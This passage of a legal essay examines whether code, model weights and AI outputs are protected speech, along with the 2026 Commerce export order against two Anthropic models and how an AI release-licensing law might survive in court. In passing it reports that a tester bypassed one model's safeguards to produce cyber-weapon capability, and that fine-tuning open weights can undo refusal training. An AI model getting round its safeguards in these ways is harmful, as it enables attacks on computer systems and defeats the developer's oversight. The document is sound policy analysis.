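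In August 2026 the company and the foundation asked the Supreme Court to take the case (No. 26-184). Their petition concerns whether the case belongs in Texas or New Jersey, and whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". Defense Distributed says the appeals courts have split on the second question. They do disagree. Krause named *Junger* and rejected its reasoning, and within weeks a federal judge in Florida had adopted her test. But the Sixth Circuit might have decided this case the same way. *Junger* was about source code, which people write partly for others to read, and a file ready for a 3D printer may not be much like that.

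The Supreme Court has not yet said whether it will hear the case. Its docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey's attorney general first waived the right to respond. The Court requested a response on 24 September, and she filed one on 25 November. Such a request means at least one Justice was interested, though the Court still denies most such petitions. If the Court takes up the code question, its answer will affect AI companies, because under the Third Circuit's rule a company must prove that its code is expressive before the government has to justify restricting it.

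### The dispute over model weights

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Combined with the model's architecture, they make up the working model. Much of the legal argument about them dates from 2024, when California's legislature was considering SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to certify that they had reasonably excluded certain hazardous capabilities, such as helping to create biological weapons that could cause mass casualties. Developers who could not certify this would have had to take precautions against such use. Such precautions are nearly impossible once anyone can download and modify a model, so the bill would have blocked some open releases. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and no court reviewed it.

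Three law professors, Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein, defended the bill in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They argued that weights are almost never anyone's expression because an automated process sets the billions of numbers, and nobody picks any of them in order to say something. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, replied that people do choose the training data, and that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer quite differently from one trained on MSNBC's. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that selecting and arranging other people's speech is expressive, even when a social media company does it with algorithms.

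His argument suits a developer who chooses texts to give a model a particular outlook. It is weaker for a general model whose developer gathered as much usable text as possible. The comparison with a social media feed is also imperfect, because feed users see the posts the company selected, while people who download weights see only numbers. *AI + 1A* (Barthold 2026), which is mainly about outputs, also points to developers' later choices about how a model should behave and what it should refuse. These choices are more deliberate, but anyone with the weights can undo many of them with further training.

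Model weights are also unreadable, and Rozenshtein (2024) treats this as their main difference from source code in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. He argues that someone who knows a little Python can follow the code for a small model, while even an expert cannot tell what the weights mean. Paradis answers that the raw bits of a digital photograph are just as unreadable, and that the Supreme Court protects music, which need not have a message in words. The photograph analogy is limited, because decoding the file reproduces the picture someone took, whereas running a model produces new text that depends on what the user typed.

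Some people do exchange weights to learn from them. In 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla led a comment to the Commerce Department warning that export controls on weights could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". Rozenshtein quotes the comment and replies that people mainly use weights to run a model, and that the research papers and source code would still be protected. But a paper is a poor substitute for the weights when a scientist wants to test a claim about how a particular model works inside, and training a copy can cost millions of dollars.

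Rozenshtein also says that courts have wisely avoided protecting object code, but this overlooks the part of *Corley* about programmers sharing it. If that part applies to weights, a laboratory that gives them to researchers for study has a fairly good claim to be communicating. The Third Circuit's test, which depends on who is communicating and why, supports the same conclusion. A company that uploads weights so that customers can run them would have a much weaker claim, even if the file were identical.

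The best argument for SB 1047 was that it regulated models for what they could do, regardless of what their weights expressed, and *Corley* allows that kind of regulation even for readable source code. Paradis tries to avoid *Corley* by separating algorithms, which carry out instructions, from weights, which are data that the algorithms consult. He would let the government regulate algorithms fairly freely but would apply strict scrutiny to rules on a language model's weights. This distinction doesn't fit modern AI very well, because the software that runs an open-weight model is generic and easy to get, and whether the model can find a security flaw or design a toxin depends mostly on its weights. Krause's comparison with aeronautical charts is also awkward for Paradis, since charts are data too.

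A better reply to *Corley* is that some models do harm through the information they provide. Corley's program unlocked a disc without anyone learning anything from it. A chatbot's instructions for growing a pathogen are dangerous only if somebody reads and follows them, so a law that restricts a model because of those instructions looks more like a law about content. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which concerned a federal ban on giving expert advice to terrorist groups, the Supreme Court refused to apply intermediate scrutiny because whether the ban applied to the plaintiffs depended on what they wanted to say. The Court still upheld the ban, deferring heavily to the government on national security.

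A model that breaks into computers by itself is much closer to Corley's program, because it can do harm without a human reading its output. A rule about autonomous hacking would probably get intermediate scrutiny, while a rule about dangerous advice might get stricter scrutiny, which the government could still satisfy with strong evidence. Many models can do both, so a judge would have to look closely at which ability the rule was written to control.

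Users may have First Amendment rights separate from the developer's. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to return a postcard before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold concludes from cases like this that Americans may receive information from any source, including a machine. Rozenshtein accepts that users may have some protection, and compares a model to a video game, which the government could not ban just because nobody reads its object code. But most people use models hosted on the developer's servers, and he argues that they do not need the weights. This is a good defense of a rule that only limits downloads, at least for ordinary users. It is weaker for someone who needs to run a model on confidential records or change how it works, and it would not support a rule that also closed off hosted access.

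Whether a model's outputs are speech is a separate question, and courts have barely begun to answer it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company over her teenage son's suicide. A federal trial judge let the case go ahead because the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". The case later settled. Barthold thinks the judge was plainly wrong. Salib and his co-authors argue in Lawfare that outputs are generally nobody's expression, but they would still strike down a law that forbade AI systems to criticise the government.

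### A worked example: one method in four forms

Suppose a university researcher invents a way to train a model to find security flaws in software. She writes a paper about it, publishes the training code in Python, builds a compiled program that scans software at the press of a button, and uploads the trained model's weights. The government wants to block the release of all four.

A researcher has firm protection for her paper. Even in *Bernstein*, officials eventually conceded that the author could publish his. To get an injunction, the government would have to show nearly certain and immediate harm.

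The First Amendment partly protects her Python code. The Second and Sixth Circuits would treat it as speech, and in the Third Circuit she could probably meet that circuit's test by showing that other researchers read the code to understand her method. The government could still restrict the code for what it does, under intermediate scrutiny. But its case would be weaker than the film studios' case against a program that worked immediately, because her code can't find flaws until someone supplies data and a lot of computing power.

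The compiled program has a weaker claim to protection. *Junger* covers only source code. *Corley* would help her if she sent the program to other programmers to examine, but customers who just press a button and act on the result look more like the traders in *Vartuli*. In the Third Circuit, she would have to explain what the program communicates and to whom, and she might not be able to do so convincingly.

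The law is undecided on whether model weights are speech. The researcher would say she released the weights with her paper so that others could check her results, and the government would say an attacker could use them to find software flaws the same evening. A judge might avoid deciding the question by assuming the weights are speech and applying intermediate scrutiny. The government would then need evidence that her model gives attackers much more than the tools they already have. It would also have to explain why a ban was necessary if a delay of a few months would give software companies time to fix the flaws the model finds.

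## Can the government require permission to release an AI model?

Congress has never passed a law that expressly requires developers to get permission before releasing an AI model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to impose such a requirement on two of Anthropic's models, then withdrew it 18 days later. No court ruled on whether the requirement was constitutional, so arguments about licensing AI releases still rest on older cases about films, park permits and encryption.

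### The rules before June 2026

The Biden administration issued the first federal export rule on model weights in January 2025. The rule covered the weights of advanced closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, but exempted weights that anyone could download. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, likens such export controls to guarding a factory whose blueprints are already online. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it blamed for stifling innovation, and stopped enforcing it.

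The exemption followed a broader principle, still in effect, that export regulations do not cover software its owner has published. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* traces this exclusion to First Amendment values of free access to information. A company that has already posted its weights can therefore argue that export controls no longer apply to them. But the Commerce Department wrote the exclusion and could narrow it. It already sets special terms for some published encryption software.

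On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which set up a voluntary review of AI models before release. The director of the NSA uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The public may have to wait longer, because the 30 days end when the partners get the model.

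The president's order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the review would therefore have gaps if major developers declined to take part. But the order left agencies' existing powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

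### The Anthropic order

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's newest and most powerful models. The letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before giving access to anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

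Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company now needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce has often sent such letters to stop chip sales to specific Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

He cited two legal provisions. The first is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The second, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying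 about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for using these provisions against every foreigner in every country.

The government's security case comes mostly from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, whose account appears in Rozenshtein (2026), *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could give users a working cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

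Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the letter rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, S&P Global (2026) reported. If Sacks was right, the government had a good reason to act quickly and privately, because a public rulemaking would have publicized the weakness while attackers could still use it. But the government did not publish its evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell whose account is more accurate.

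Noble and McSherry (2026), in the EFF article *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, called the administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best" and at worst unconstitutional. Their constitutional objection was to the Pentagon's earlier decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. A judge later ruled for Anthropic on a First Amendment claim in its suit over the label, but that suit concerns retaliation, not prior restraint.

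EFF's worry about retaliation also applies to the export letter, because an official who does not have to give reasons can disguise a grudge as a security concern. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the letter, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. But within two weeks, officials also asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, which suggests that their concern about hacking was more than an excuse to punish one company.

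### Is using a hosted model an export?

Before reaching the First Amendment, a court would probably have asked whether Commerce had the power to send the letter. Export rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The Harvard Law Review doubts that answering a prompt is a release, because the user gets text and never sees the weights or source code. In 2016, Commerce said that potential access to a technology was not a release.

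Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had also said, in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely through the cloud is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access. The bill suggests that the House thought Commerce lacked this power, although legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm powers that an agency already has.

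Commerce could point to distillation, in which a rival trains a model on a large number of another model's answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies do this. But by the same reasoning, Commerce would have to control the release of object code to foreigners in the United States, since engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The regulations expressly say that such a release is not an export.

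Rozenshtein suggests the government could better argue that some of the models' answers are themselves controlled technology, for instance if they contain information needed to build attack software. This argument would avoid the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and named no particular answers. To justify a blanket ban this way, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers.

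### The Legion lawsuit

One of Anthropic's customers sued over the letter, though Anthropic did not. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, had built its platform on Anthropic's models and employed developers in Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order and said it would seek an injunction against enforcement while the case continued, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It mainly argued that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers.

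Legion also argued that the order unlawfully restricted "informational materials", a phrase from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most US sanctions. Under a 1988 amendment, the president cannot use that law to stop books, films, news and similar materials from crossing the border. Lutnick had cited the Export Control Reform Act instead, but Commerce generally cannot use that Act to control items that the sanctions exception protects, so Legion's argument could still apply. However, sanctions officials read the exception as covering works that already exist, and a model generates its answer only after the user asks for it. A win for Legion on this point would have rested on a statute that protects free speech values, so the court would not have had to decide what the First Amendment requires.

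On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5. On 30 June he told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Legion then dropped its suit, so no judge decided whether Commerce had the power to issue the order or whether the order violated the First Amendment. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

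### Requests, pressure and the unpublished framework

While the Anthropic order was in force, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of trusted partners first. Sam Altman told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period" (Stan, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, 2026). OpenAI complied but said that such reviews were not sustainable (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The White House was meanwhile publicly urging Meta to join the voluntary review.

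On 3 August the White House announced that it had finalised the review framework required by the June executive order, but it did not disclose the text, the tests or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued for the documents on 1 September. The group complains that the administration has never stated the framework's legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

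Under *Vullo*, a request becomes coercion when a reasonable listener would hear a threat of government action in it. A reply Kessler gave in July is unusually direct evidence of such a threat. S&P Global reported that when he was asked whether the government could make the next AI company come forward, he said companies had now learned that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of anyone who skipped the voluntary review. The bureau had just used those tools on Anthropic. Kessler spoke after OpenAI had agreed to its staggered launch, so his reply cannot show what officials told OpenAI, but any company now considering refusing a review would have reason to take it seriously.

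The government could reply that officials may warn a company about the legal consequences of a dangerous release, and *Bantam Books* left some room for honest consultation about what the law requires. That defence depends on Commerce having the power to do what Kessler described, which is doubtful for hosted models. A company that sued would have to show that officials were suppressing speech, because the First Amendment does not protect companies from pressure over ordinary products.

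### Publishing weights and offering hosted access

A company's free speech claim depends on how it releases its model. If it publishes the weights, it has to argue that the file itself communicates something. A company that offers hosted access instead keeps the weights and sends users text, so it can rely on the public's right to receive information even if no court treats weights as speech. The government would answer that hosted access is a commercial service, and that customers' wish to read the results doesn't exempt it from safety rules.

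Hosted access also gives the government milder options than a ban. A company can block certain requests, check who its customers are, watch for attacks and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Courts applying strict scrutiny would expect the government to try these measures first. None of them works well for published weights, because developers lose control once others have copies, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

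The practical case for advance review is therefore strongest for open-weight models, although the export rules largely exempt them once they are public. Allen says the White House framework covers only models whose developers keep their code private. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

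### The June letter and the Freedman safeguards

The government would argue that the *Freedman* safeguards did not apply to the June letter, because Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models for what they could do to computer systems, regardless of any ideas they expressed. If a court treated the letter as a licence for speech, it would satisfy none of the safeguards.

*Freedman* requires a decision within a short, fixed time. Lutnick's restriction applied "until further notice", and he set no date for deciding on a licence. Commerce lifted it after 18 days, but nothing in the letter would have stopped officials from keeping it in place for years.

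Companies also had no guarantee of prompt court review. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual statute on judicial review of agencies. A company can still argue in court that an order is unconstitutional or exceeds Commerce's powers, but it must start the case itself and may wait months for a ruling.

The letter also reversed the burden that *Freedman* puts on the government. Anthropic had to apply for permission, while Commerce did not have to go to court or prove that the models were dangerous. The letter would be hard to defend even under *Thomas*, the more lenient precedent on content-neutral permits, because a judge cannot easily check a finding of unacceptable risk when officials have given no reasons for it.

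Urgency is the government's best defence, since Fable was already on sale and officials believed attackers could misuse it immediately. Urgency could justify a restriction of a few days while the government prepared its evidence. It is a weaker reason for avoiding a judge altogether, because courts can issue temporary orders within hours and examine classified evidence in private.

### Designing a licence that could survive in court

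Suppose Congress passed a law with the protections that the June letter lacked. A developer would have to submit for testing any model that crossed a published threshold for hacking or for helping to make biological weapons. The agency would then have 30 days to act. To block the release, it would have to go to court and prove that the model was dangerous, and the court would have to rule promptly. If the agency did nothing within the 30 days, the developer could release the model.

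Mark and Scher think courts would probably uphold a licence along these lines even if models are speech. They compare it to federal approval of aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors. They call it an "administrative prior restraint", which courts permit if the standards are clear, the decision is quick, judicial review is available and the government has to justify a refusal. They distinguish this from an outright ban on publication, but a developer whose application fails still cannot publish. Those procedures were also designed for obscenity, so they do not settle whether the government may suppress protected speech because it is dangerous.

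If weights are speech, the level of scrutiny depends largely on what the threshold measures. A threshold for autonomous hacking would probably get intermediate scrutiny, and the government would have a good chance of winning if it could show that models above the threshold made attacks substantially easier. A threshold for advice on growing pathogens would more likely get strict scrutiny.

For that situation, Mark and Scher rely on *Holder*, in which the government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. *Holder* supports the claim that national security is a compelling interest. But the law in that case punished people for working with designated terrorist groups, left them free to speak independently, and did not require anyone to get official approval before publishing. A judge could accept the government's interest and still apply the heavy presumption against prior restraints,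 in which case the agency would need strong evidence about the particular model.

The 30-day deadline might also be too long. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld a customs law on obscene imports by reading it to require officials to go to court within 14 days and the court to decide within 60 more. Testing an AI model takes longer than reviewing photographs, so a judge might accept 30 days, especially if Congress also set a deadline for the court. The classified benchmarks in the executive order would be harder to defend, because developers could not tell whether they needed a licence. Congress could require the agency to publish the abilities it tests and the scores that trigger review, while keeping the test questions secret.

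If weights are not speech, the law would be much easier to defend as applied to open-weight models. Courts uphold ordinary safety regulation if Congress had a rational reason for it, and they would not require the *Freedman* safeguards. The agency would still have to stay within the statute and follow fair procedures, and it could not punish a company for its politics by refusing a licence. Applying the law to hosted models would remain more complicated, because users could still claim a right to receive the models' answers.

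In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system either way. Without them, a licensing law might operate for years before a court ruled that weights were speech and struck it down, perhaps just as the government needed to stop a dangerous release. The protections would also make favouritism harder. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for protection against favouritism shortly before the June letter, in an essay arguing that the government should be able to block models that independent assessors find unacceptably risky.

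The main drawback is that an agency short of technical staff might miss the deadline, and the developer could then publish dangerous weights that nobody could recall. Congress could reduce this risk by letting a judge grant one short extension if the agency's tests had already found a specific danger. An extension available for any unfinished review would be much harder to justify, because the agency could then delay a release by working slowly.
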